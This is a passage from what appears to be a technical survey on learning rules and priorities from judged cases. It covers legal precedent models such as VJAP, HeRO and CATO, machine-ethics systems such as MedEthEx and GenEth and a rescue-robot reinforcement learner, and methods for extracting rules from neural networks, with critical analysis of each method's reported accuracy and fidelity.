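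To predict a case's outcome, VJAP builds arguments about the trade-offs between values, supports them with precedents, and combines the weights into a degree of confidence that the plaintiff should win. Grabmair used 121 cases with at least one factor on each side. In the leave-one-out test, VJAP learned from 120 cases and predicted the remaining one. In the five-fold test, it learned from about four fifths of the cases each time.

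| Method | Leave-one-out accuracy | Five-fold accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VJAP, citing only earlier cases | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| VJAP, citing any training case | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| VJAP, judging each legal issue separately | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Adding up the learned weights for each side | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| Always predicting that the plaintiff wins | 61.2% | 61.2% |

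The best version of VJAP was about as accurate as naive Bayes and wrote out legal arguments for its predictions. But adding up the weights did nearly as well, so the arguments contributed little to accuracy. Even the version that cites only earlier cases learned its weights from later ones, so the test does not show that it could have predicted the decisions at the time. Grabmair considered the dataset too small for tests of statistical significance. Earlier researchers had chosen the cases to cover many factors and issues rather than sampling them at random.

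Some of the learned weights are hard to interpret as priorities. Across the 121 leave-one-out runs, VJAP usually gave a high weight to how much a lack of security measures harms the plaintiff's claim to property. But the weight for how far a noncompetition agreement protects confidentiality varied between runs, with values spread almost evenly over the whole range. The cases hardly determined this weight, so someone who saw only one run could mistake an essentially random number for a finding about the law.

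Johnston and Governatori (2003), in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, wanted a program to learn both the rules and their priorities. In defeasible logic, a theory consists of rules for and against a conclusion, with an order of superiority to settle conflicts. A theory can also include defeaters, which block a conclusion without supporting its opposite, as a release from a promise does. Johnston and Governatori show that finding the smallest theory that fits the data is NP-hard, so their program, HeRO, works greedily. In each round, it tries candidate rules at every position in the order of superiority and adds the rule that most increases the number of correct verdicts. It stops when no rule would increase that number.

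HeRO was tested on made-up applications for a benefit paid to pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Each application had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. HeRO learned to refuse the benefit by default and to grant it to spouses who were at least 60, were in the country and had limited savings, with an exception based on the distance to the hospital. This theory was 99.8 percent accurate, compared with about 99 percent for neural networks.

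Yet the theory leaves out the requirement to have paid contributions in four of the last five years. It also applies the women's pension age of 60 to men, whose pension age in the scheme is 65. On another dataset that tested each condition in isolation, HeRO's accuracy was only 82 percent, and a neural network's was 77 percent. The earlier high accuracy did not reveal the missing conditions, but anyone who compared HeRO's short theory with the scheme's rules could have noticed them.

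HeRO also reproduced 90 percent of 125 Japanese credit decisions with eight rules, and 97 percent with 16. DefGen, a program inspired by Governatori and Stranieri's proposal to mine defeasible rules from legal databases, reached 84 to 87 percent with about 50 rules. These figures may partly reflect how well the rules fit the records they were learned from. Neither dataset contains court decisions, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether judges' decisions follow such rules.

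### Dividing cases into issues

With 26 factors, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible case descriptions, and each precedent settles only a few of them. *Mason* has three factors for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. In the result model, it settles every case that has those three plaintiff factors and no defendant factors beyond those two. That covers 2¹⁰ × 2², or 4,096, descriptions, one in 16,384. Reducing the reason to two plaintiff factors would only double that count. Real disputes probably cluster around familiar combinations, so precedents should settle a larger share of them. Still, a consistent casebase can leave even simple conflicts unresolved. In Liu and colleagues' example, no precedent compares bribery with the possibility of reverse engineering, so a case with only these two factors could be decided for either side.

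One solution is to apply precedents to each issue in a case separately. To win a trade secret claim, the plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and kept secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it despite a confidential relationship. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) assign five to seven factors to each of the five issues. They argue that a few leading cases per issue are therefore enough.

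The grouping by issue uses 23 of CATO's factors. These form about 8.4 million combinations for whole cases, but only 320 when each issue is counted separately. Courts need far fewer than 320 precedents to cover these, because one decision settles several combinations. Some factors also decide an issue by their nature. For example, a plaintiff who has waived confidentiality loses on that issue even if there was a formal nondisclosure agreement.

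Separating the issues also makes more of each precedent usable. Suppose a defendant bribed an employee to obtain a secret, and the plaintiff had taken security measures, but others could have reverse-engineered the product. In *Mason*, security measures outweighed ease of copying, but the case involved a breach of confidence instead of bribery. If one reason has to support the whole verdict, the reason taken from *Mason* must include the breach of confidence, so *Mason* does not apply to the bribery case. If each issue has its own reason, *Mason* can still apply to whether the information was valuable, because the breach is irrelevant to that issue. However, Bench-Capon had to list security measures under value as well as under secrecy to get this result, so the priorities a court inherits depend partly on how the factors are grouped.

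Judges may not keep the issues separate either. VJAP's accuracy fell from 79 to 69 percent when each issue was evaluated in isolation. The full version includes arguments that connect issues, for example that a product is so valuable that the plaintiff needs less evidence of having protected it. Grabmair takes the difference as strong evidence that legal requirements depend on one another. His dataset is small, but a ten-point drop is a reason to be cautious about treating the issues as independent.

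### The dispute over intermediate factors

CATO also has intermediate factors, which lie between the basic factors and the issues. Canavotto and Horty (2023), in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, argue that decisions about these should bind later courts too. In their example, two parents, Jo and Jack, decide whether their children can have ice cream. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and she was inattentive in class. Jo judges that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and lets her have ice cream because behavior at home matters more. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream.

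If Jo's intermediate judgments count, Jack has to say yes, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school. If only the basic factors count, Jo has ranked folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive, but has not compared making a bed with interrupting a teacher, so Jack can decide either way.

Leaving out the intermediate level can also create priorities that nobody intended. Suppose another child folded her clothes, was inattentive in class and turned in her homework. Jo decides that the homework makes up for the inattention, so the child behaved well at home and at school and can have ice cream. If this decision is recorded using only the basic factors, with folded clothes as the reason, then folding clothes takes priority over inattention. Jack would then have to give ice cream to an inattentive child who folded her clothes but did no homework, even though Jo never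 compared folding clothes with inattention.

Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors, unlike issues, are not part of the law. Issues come from statutes, leading precedents and authoritative commentaries, and judges have to address them. In his view, the engineers who analyzed the cases created the intermediate factors, and judges might not recognize them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade secrets, but they want to model normative reasoning more generally, including in AI ethics.

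The example of Jo is convincing because she herself says that behavior at home matters more, so her intermediate judgments are part of the labeled example. If an engineer adds the same categories afterwards, they are background knowledge, and the resulting priorities may commit people to comparisons they never made.

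## Eliciting moral priorities from human judgments

Morality has no equivalent of published court decisions for a program to learn from, so researchers have to ask people for verdicts. Most of this work follows W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties but had no formula for deciding between them. People write the list of duties or reasons, ethicists or other judges decide some dilemmas, and a program infers from their verdicts which considerations take priority.

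### When to question a patient's refusal

MedEthEx, an early program of this kind, gives advice on medical dilemmas. Its designers, Anderson, Anderson and Armen, object in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that Ross's reliance on considered opinion lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a decision procedure that agrees with expert ethicists' judgments about particular cases.

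The program handles a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not, for example because the patient believes a false rumor.

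The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. A positive difference means the duty favors the better action.

| Case | Treatment refused, and why | Better action | Harm | Quality of life | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lifesaving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | Relief from the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
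| 3 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | Simple surgery on a large facial growth, probably because of depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

These are the four positive examples. Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and gives four negative ones. The learner looks for lower bounds on the differences that let in every positive example and no negative one. It found four clauses, and one action is better than the other if any of them holds:

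    autonomy ≥ 3
    harm ≥ −1,  quality of life ≥ −3,  autonomy ≥ −1
    harm ≥ 1,  autonomy ≥ −2
    quality of life ≥ 3,  autonomy ≥ −2

In effect, this is a default rule with an exception. The doctor should accept a refusal unless it is less than fully autonomous and would lead to either some avoidable harm or a large loss in quality of life.

The 18 possible cases combine three levels of harm, three levels of lost quality of life and two levels of autonomy. The clauses decide all 18, which Anderson and colleagues regard as support for their approach. However, comparison with the four training cases is enough to settle 12 of the 14 new verdicts. Case 1 shows that a fully autonomous refusal prevails even when the patient has the most to lose, so it should also prevail in the eight cases where less is at stake. Similar comparisons settle four more. In the remaining two cases, a refusal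 that is not fully autonomous would lead to harm but no loss in quality of life. The program advises the doctor to try again, which is plausible, but none of the training cases establishes it.

Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming partly because giving each duty a fixed numerical weight would not work. Two of the four cases are enough to show this. Let h, q and a be the weights of harm, quality of life and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3a > 4h + 4q. Case 3 requires 2h + 2q > 2a, or 4h + 4q > 4a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

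### GenEth and its test on ethicists

In MedEthEx, people fixed the duties and their scales before learning began. Its successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), builds up the list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is better and names the features that matter. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, the program points out the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing one. ILASP, by contrast, would leave one of the two cases unexplained and incur a penalty.

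One of their examples concerns a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist judged six cases. The car should intervene if the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, for instance, but not if the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. It should stop a driver who is speeding for no good reason, but not one who is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital. From these cases GenEth learned that one action is better than another if any of the following holds:

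    staying in lane ≥ 1
    preventing collisions ≥ 1
    preventing imminent harm to people ≥ 1
    keeping to the speed limit ≥ 1,  preventing imminent harm ≥ −1
    staying in lane, driver autonomy, speed limit and preventing imminent harm all ≥ −1

The fourth clause contains the exception for the hospital trip. But the principle can contradict itself. Suppose taking control would avoid a collision with a bale of hay but endanger a pedestrian. The second clause then ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone, while the third ranks them in the opposite order. No training case involved a conflict between these two duties, so the learner did not limit either clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted driving system might face, and expect further cases to refine the principle.

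In an evaluation of GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and the treatment refusals that MedEthEx covered. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (88 percent), and a majority agreed with it on every question. They disagreed most about treatment refusals.

The test is less demanding than these figures suggest. Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases, where GenEth was bound to reproduce the verdicts it had been trained on. One of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85 percent, while guessing between two actions would produce agreement about half the time. This is good evidence that outside ethicists mostly share the training verdicts, but weaker evidence that the principle extends correctly to new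 cases, since only 11 questions were new. The ethicists judged actions rather than the principle itself, so the test does not show whether they would have accepted its clauses.

Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about. This restriction makes it easier to get consistent training data, but it excludes many of the conflicts that people might want a ranking for.

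*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent that explains its decisions with arguments and learns from cases judged by ethicists how to prioritize the ethical consequences of its actions. Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi have applied inductive logic programming to codes of ethics in customer service. These codes consist largely of general principles such as honesty, so the researchers aim to learn more specific rules from employees' answers that people have judged ethical or unethical.

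### Adding one priority at a time

GenEth relearns its whole principle whenever the ethicist adds a case, so one new verdict can change many of its other answers. Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed a more gradual method in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), which applies the reason model of precedent to moral verdicts. Whoever judges a case gives a reason, as a court does, and later judges must respect the resulting priority. Several people can therefore build a system together without first agreeing on a general principle. One drawback is that early judges constrain all later ones.

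In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) adapt this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also push someone into the water by moving onto that person's square on the bridge.

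The robot starts with no moral rules, and its only reward is for fast delivery. At each step, it does the following:

1. It notes the morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water, and finds the defaults that apply.
2. If no single move satisfies all of them, it follows its priorities. If these leave more than one acceptable set of defaults, it picks one at random.
3. It rules out every move that violates the obligations it has chosen, and takes whichever remaining move is best for the delivery.
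4. If the move was wrong, a moral judge names the obligation that the robot should have followed and the reason for it.
5. The robot adds a default that links this reason to this obligation, unless it already has one. It then ranks that default above all the defaults it has just acted on.

Suppose the robot has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but not which default takes priority. A person on the bridge now blocks the way to a drowning person. The robot picks a default at random and waits. The judge replies that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning, so the robot ranks the rescue default above the waiting default. The next time this happens, it will go to the rescue even though this means pushing the other person into the water, and the judge alone determines whether that is right.

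Step 5 can also create priorities that no judge intended. Suppose the robot knows only the waiting default, and someone is drowning on its side of the river while another person crosses the bridge. The robot could stay off the bridge and rescue the swimmer, but it has not yet learned to rescue anyone. When the judge says it should rescue the swimmer, the robot adds the rescue default and ranks it above the waiting default, although the two did not conflict. If they conflict later, the robot will push someone off the bridge because of a verdict that did not concern such a choice.

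Contradictory feedback causes a more serious problem, because the published algorithm adds rankings but never removes them. If one judge puts rescuing above waiting and another puts waiting above rescuing, each default defeats the other. Under the robot's definitions, it then has no obligation when the two conflict and may continue its delivery. Further feedback about such conflicts would not help, because the robot ranks a corrected default only above those it has just acted on, and here it has acted on none. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. For a first implementation, they planned to replace the human judge with a program that always gives consistent answers.

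Their paper reports no experiments. In a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a prototype and tested it in simulated versions of the bridge world. The prototype trains a separate neural network for the task of rescuing people, and enforces the constraint against pushing them by blocking dangerous moves. It learned its defaults from feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also compared it with a more common design that builds moral goals into the rewards, and describes the results as promising, though they also revealed limitations. Because the judge in these tests was a program with handwritten rules, the tests show that the prototype can recover a theory already written down, but not that it can learn one from people.

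### Estimating the weights of reasons

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) give each reason a numerical weight, because a ranking of individual reasons does not determine when several weaker reasons together outweigh a stronger one. Other considerations can change this weight. An attenuator reduces it, an amplifier increases it, and an undercutter sets it to zero.

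In their example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise has a weight of 2 and her hunger a weight of 3. Each of you would enjoy the cake, which adds 2 to both sides. Your niece stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against giving her the cake. If she regrets the theft, this weight falls by 2. If your mother releases you from the promise, it no longer counts.

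| Situation | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither regret nor release | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | eat it |
| Regret only | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | either |
| Release only | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | either |
| Regret and release | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | give it away |

Attenuators also avoid the objection to weights that arose with MedEthEx. Suppose respect for a refusal weighs 13, and a lack of full autonomy reduces this by 10. Some harm weighs 4 and severe harm 8, while a moderate loss in quality of life weighs 2 and a large one 4. These weights give the same verdict as MedEthEx in all 18 cases. The contradiction therefore does not rule out weights in general. It arose because the original scoring made a fully autonomous refusal only slightly stronger than a confused one.

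In this approach, people specify the considerations and how they affect one another, and a genetic algorithm learns only the weights from the data. The algorithm starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It keeps the better sets, combines parts of them, changes some weights at random, and repeats the process for 100 generations.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method on artificial cases. They generated a random structure of considerations with hidden weights, calculated the verdicts for 500 cases with five options each, and used 200 for training and 300 for testing. The training set stayed at 200 cases as they added considerations, so it covered a smaller share of the possible cases. Five considerations allow at most 32 combinations, while 50 can allow more than a thousand trillion. Accuracy on the test cases was still about 90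 percent with 50 considerations and well above 80 percent with 100.

They also replaced some of the training verdicts with random ones. The next table gives the accuracy on test cases, in percent, for four formulas that calculate how considerations change each other's weights. The last column gives the accuracy without learning, when every consideration has the same weight.

| Formula | Correct labels | 10% random | 40% random | Equal weights |
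|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| Mixed, version 1 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Mixed, version 2 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

Random verdicts had almost no effect, even when they replaced 40 percent of the labels, partly because the structure alone gives the right answer in most cases. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate that learning the weights adds 30 to 40 percentage points, but the figures in the table suggest 22 to 28. Random errors are also the easiest kind to tolerate, because they do not point consistently toward any other set of weights. Real judges might all share a bias, such as giving too little weight to promises made to strangers, and the algorithm would then learn that bias.

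The bigger limitation is that every verdict came from a set of weights within a structure the learner already knew. ILASP had the same advantage with its imaginary travelers. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking ethicists to describe the structure of real cases, but they have not yet tried this. They concede an advantage to GenEth, which produces principles in a logical language, while their method produces only numbers. However, GenEth cannot learn from inconsistent verdicts until someone removes the inconsistencies.

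### When people allow others to cut in line

Ordinary people often agree on a rule without being able to list its exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the rule against cutting in line. The study recruited 407 people online, of whom 301 passed an attention check. Each participant imagined waiting at a deli, for a bathroom or at airport security, and judged whether various people could go ahead of the line. In one of the 25 scenarios, someone only wanted to ask the deli cashier for a new spoon.

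Participants also estimated how each person's cutting in would affect those waiting and the person doing it, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that position could cut in. The share who allowed cutting in varied gradually across scenarios. A simple exception, such as allowing people to cut in if they do not want the main service, would have divided the scenarios into two clear groups. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the answers about what would happen if everyone in that position could cut in. People might use this question to find exceptions, but they might also adjust their estimates to fit a verdict they have already reached.

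Awad and colleagues represent these judgments in a SEP-net, which has three layers: the scenario, a person's evaluation of it, and the verdict. For each scenario, the simpler of their two versions, SEP-Table, divides the answers to each evaluation question into four groups and records the most common verdict in each group. To predict a new person's verdict, it looks up the group for each of that person's answers and takes a majority vote of the recorded verdicts.

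| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost | 78.7% |
| SEP-SVM, which replaces the tables with statistical classifiers | 78.3% |
| Random forest, another combination of decision trees | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |

Awad and colleagues say that their model outperforms standard methods, but it has the same accuracy as XGBoost, which they ran with its default settings. The precision and recall they report imply that about 42 percent of the answers allowed cutting in, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 58 percent of the time. SEP-Table therefore improves on that baseline, and it trains in 22 milliseconds, compared with 109 for XGBoost.

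Still, the model has not learned what makes something an exception. It keeps separate tables for the spoon and for every other reason, so it has no table for a new reason for cutting in line. It also needs each person's estimates of the consequences before it can predict their verdict. GenEth's clauses apply to any case that an ethicist can describe in terms of GenEth's duties, but ethicists tested them on only 11 new cases.

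## Training a network first and extracting rules from it

FOLD, ILASP and the argumentation learners learn rules directly from labeled examples. Another approach is to train a neural network on the examples and then extract rules from the network. Its supporters argue that networks find patterns that rule learners miss, especially in images, and that a second program can then make those patterns readable. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, review 132 methods for extracting rules or similar knowledge from trained models. They see extraction as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability.

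The usual measure of success is fidelity, which is how often the extracted rules agree with the network, rather than accuracy, which is how often they agree with people's verdicts. Rules with perfect fidelity therefore make the same errors as the network.

### Querying a network or reading its units

Some extraction methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it cases, record its outputs, and learn rules from the cases using those outputs as labels. These methods work with any classifier and can create as many new cases as they need. Other methods use the network's weights or the activity of its units.

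Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, read the weights. Their method relies on a property of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. One can therefore divide the possible cases into groups within which every unit is a simple linear function of the inputs. Their example is a small network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. After simplification, it computes

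    n1 = max(0, 3·red + large − 3)
    n2 = max(0, red + large − 1)
    ripe if n1 + n2 ≥ 1

where `red` and `large` are 1 or 0, and `large` covers medium and big tomatoes. Both units output 1 for a large red tomato and 0 for any other, so the network is equivalent to the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and large.

Rules derived in this way always agree with the network, but there can be thousands of them. For a network with nine hidden units trained on the Adult income data, NN2Rules produced 12,802 rules, more than the 1,793 distinct descriptions of high-income people in the training data. Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case left 553, with a fidelity of 99.2 percent. NN2Rules doesn't look for defaults and exceptions, and it always adds features in the same order, which splits what could be one rule into several.

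### Guiding FOLD with feature attributions

Farhad Shakerin, who developed FOLD with Gopal Gupta, wanted to use a trained model to avoid the mistakes of greedy search. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) uses the model to show which features matter in each case. The first version of his method, LIME-FOLD, gets this information from LIME, an existing tool for explaining single predictions.

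1. LIME takes one case, such as a heart patient, and creates many variants of it by changing features at random.
2. It records the model's prediction for each variant and fits a linear formula to them, giving more weight to variants that resemble the patient.
3. The features with the largest coefficients become the explanation. For one patient whom the model classified as having heart disease, they included high cholesterol and a certain type of chest pain.
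4. LIME-FOLD repeats this for every training case, deletes the features that did not matter in that case, and runs FOLD on what remains.

On the Adult data, LIME-FOLD learned six rules and ALEPH learned nearly 130, and LIME-FOLD's rules were more accurate. Shakerin compares the rules with the correct labels but does not report their fidelity to the model.

The second version, SHAP-FOLD, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the features responsible for it. This can help with the earlier example of driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France, which FOLD could not handle. Suppose a model gives legal combinations of country and side a score of 1 and illegal ones a score of 0, so the average over all four is 0.5. Knowing only the country or only the side leaves the average at 0.5, but knowing that someone is driving on the left in Britain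 raises it to 1. The Shapley values split this increase equally, giving each feature 0.25. SHAP-FOLD then uses a data-mining technique to find combinations of feature values with high total contributions and turns them into rules.

The rules depend on how reliable the attributions are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that LIME and SHAP can both mislead when features are strongly correlated. Two equally accurate models trained on the same data can also produce very different feature rankings, and FOLD would then probably learn different exceptions from each.

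### Learning rules over the filters of an image network

Images don't come with named facts from which to build rules. Parth Padalkar and others in Gupta's group developed NeSyFOLD, which gets these facts from a convolutional network, which detects visual patterns with units called filters. NeSyFOLD first trains the network to classify images, then records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each training image. It converts each response to "on" or "off" using a threshold for that filter. A version of FOLD-SE then learns default rules with exceptions from the resulting table, which has one row per image and one column per filter.

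Finally, the method labels the filters by comparing the parts of images that activate them with objects people have marked. For pictures of rooms, the finished program might contain

    bedroom(X) :- bed(X), not ab1(X).
    ab1(X)     :- stove(X).

Here `bed(X)` means that a filter labeled "bed" is on for image X. The program classifies an image as a bedroom if it appears to contain a bed, unless it also appears to contain a stove.

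Ordinary training spreads information over many filters, which leads to long rule sets. Sawant and Krejčí report that Elite BackProp, a training method that makes each class rely on only a few filters, often reduced the number of rules by more than 60 percent. In 2025, the group added a term to the training objective that pushes filters toward being either on or off for particular classes, so that applying the threshold discards less information. Another version from 2025 works with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no comparable filters. It adds a layer in which only a few units are active for any image, and learns rules over that layer's units.

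This answers one objection from Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, that NeSyFOLD depends on convolutional networks when transformers have overtaken them. They also object that the labeling step leaves out the exception predicates. A reader of the program above sees the name `bed`, but has to work out what `ab1` stands for. Labels can also mislead, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. If the "bed" filter also responds to sofas, the rule looks sensible but can treat a sofa as a bed.

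### Rebuilding a network layer by layer

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) translates every layer of a network into rules, working backward from the output. It uses C5.0, a standard program for learning decision trees. One example is a network with four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1.

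1. C5.0 learns to predict the network's output from the second hidden layer. One condition is enough. The output is 0 if a certain unit's activity is at most −0.37, and 1 otherwise.
2. This condition becomes a label in its own right, and C5.0 learns to predict it from the first hidden layer. It holds if one of the units there is either at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
3. C5.0 learns to predict these two new conditions from the inputs. The first holds if both inputs are 0, and the second if both are 1.

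With readable names in place of the unit numbers and thresholds, the program is

    output(0) :- same.
    output(1) :- not same.
    same :- low.
    same :- high.
    low  :- a = 0, b = 0.
    high :- a = 1, b = 1.

The program is stratified because each layer's conditions depend only on the layer before it. It uses `not` only to express the opposite of a threshold condition. The method does not search for a general rule with rare exceptions.

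Trieu and Son tested the method on two artificial datasets in which each case consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. In the first, the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. In the second, it depends on whether an odd number of the first three do. The other numbers don't affect the label.

| Dataset | Network | Extracted program | Decision tree learned directly from the data |
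|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant numbers | 96.3% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| Three relevant numbers | 91.9% | 83.4% | 52.3% |

These results are good evidence that training a network first can help. On the harder task, the decision tree was barely more accurate than guessing, while the program extracted from the network was right in more than four fifths of cases. However, greedy learners are known to do poorly on this kind of pattern, and the pattern may be less common in human judgments.

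Trieu and Son calculate fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, which doesn't show how often the two agree on individual cases. On the harder task, the accuracies are 91.9 and 83.4 percent, so the two could disagree on 8.5 to 24.7 percent of cases, and the actual fidelity could be between about 75 and 92 percent.

The program grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to read. They used it to analyze the network instead. They counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that only a few mattered. They therefore trained a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128, and it was just as accurate.

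### Explaining a network's food preferences

ILASP can explain networks that rank options because it learns weak constraints, which assign penalties to outcomes. Fossemò and colleagues asked 54 people to sort 21 recipes each and turned each person's answers into 210 comparisons, some marked as uncertain. They trained a separate network for each person, and these networks predicted held-out comparisons with an average accuracy of 83 percent.

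For the ten people with the most accurate networks, each person's network then ranked new pairs of recipes, and ILASP used these rankings as ordering examples. One theory of the kind ILASP learns penalizes dairy products in first courses, then stewing, and then favors difficult recipes, meat and vegetables, in that order of priority.

Fossemò and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the search with principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many features as a few combinations. The first uses these combinations to select 15 of the original features, and the second gives the combinations directly to ILASP. They also tested local explanations, which cover only pairs similar to one particular pair.

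| What ILASP explains | Training pairs | Fidelity | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, every feature | 45 | 66.6% | 72 s |
| All pairs, every feature | 105 | 71.6% | 1.7 hours |
| All pairs, every feature | 190 | 65.0% | 6.2 hours |
| All pairs, 15 selected features | 105 | 73.7% | 16 min |
| All pairs, 10 combinations | 105 | 72.4% | 13 s |
| One pair and similar ones | 105 | 86.1% | 3 min |
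| One pair and nearly identical ones | 105 | 98.1% | 4 s |

A theory that disagrees with the network on more than a quarter of pairs is a rough summary at best. The 98 percent in the last row is easier to reach than it looks, because the network often gives the same answer to almost all training pairs when they are nearly identical, so a theory with a single preference is usually enough. The local figures also leave out the 5 to 10 percent of pairs for which ILASP returned an empty theory.

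The researchers also trained ILASP directly on the people's own comparisons. With the 15 selected features, it predicted 78 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, but took 43 hours on average. With slightly more pairs labeled by the network, it took under two hours, but its fidelity was only 66 percent. Using the network's labels seems to have made the search easier, but probably did not produce better descriptions of what people like. The two percentages come from different test pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

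### What 95 percent fidelity can hide

High overall fidelity is weak evidence that a rule set captures rare exceptions. Suppose a network judges 1,000 cases in which someone made a promise. It decides that the person should keep the promise in 960 of them and break it in the other 40, which involve an emergency. The following rule sets have almost the same fidelity.

| Rule set | Agreement on the 960 ordinary cases | Agreement on the 40 exceptions | Fidelity |
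|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep every promise" | 960 | 0 | 96% |
| A | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| B | 912 | 38 | 95% |
| C | 910 | 40 | 95% |

The simplest rule has the highest fidelity of the four, even though it contains no exceptions. In this example, fidelity alone guarantees that the rules capture some of the exceptions only if it is above 96 percent, and half of them only if it reaches 98 percent. A small test set makes this worse, since 100 random cases would include only about four emergencies.

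Methods that aim for short rule sets are especially likely to lose exceptions. At its default threshold, FOLD-SE would drop any rule that covers fewer than five cases in this example. It could keep a single exception that covers 40 emergencies. But if the 40 emergencies were of ten kinds with nothing in common, with four cases of each, it would drop all ten exceptions.

Lal and Mithal found a similar gap in real data. They used a simplified version of TREPAN, a black-box method from the 1990s, to approximate their networks with decision trees. For a network that judged whether cars were acceptable, the tree's fidelity was 95.1 percent on all test cases but only 38.5 percent on those the network got wrong. Since only two verdicts were possible, the tree was right about the other 61.5 percent. The tree therefore usually couldn't explain the network's mistakes, because it didn't make them. The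 percentages suggest that there were only 13 such mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. Rules read from the network's weights had the same problem once Lal and Mithal shortened the list. On data about nursery school admissions, the short list had a fidelity of 98.5 percent overall and 53.1 percent on the network's mistakes.

One remedy is to report fidelity on the exceptions separately. Black-box methods can also generate more of the rare cases. The original TREPAN does this, while Lal and Mithal's version used only the existing training data. For example, one could run the network on a thousand emergencies instead of 40 and learn rules from its outputs. The rules would describe the network more faithfully, but if it had been trained on only 40 emergencies, many of its outputs might not match what people would decide.

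### Letting the rules replace the network

When the rules make the decisions themselves, their accuracy matters more than their fidelity to the original network. In NeSyFOLD, for example, the network only detects visual patterns, and the rules classify the image.

If "keep every promise" only describes the network, readers will wrongly expect the network to require keeping the promise in the 40 emergencies. If the rule itself decides cases, readers can see that it has no exception for emergencies and can add one. Until someone does, the rule gives the wrong verdict in those 40 cases, which the network would have judged correctly.

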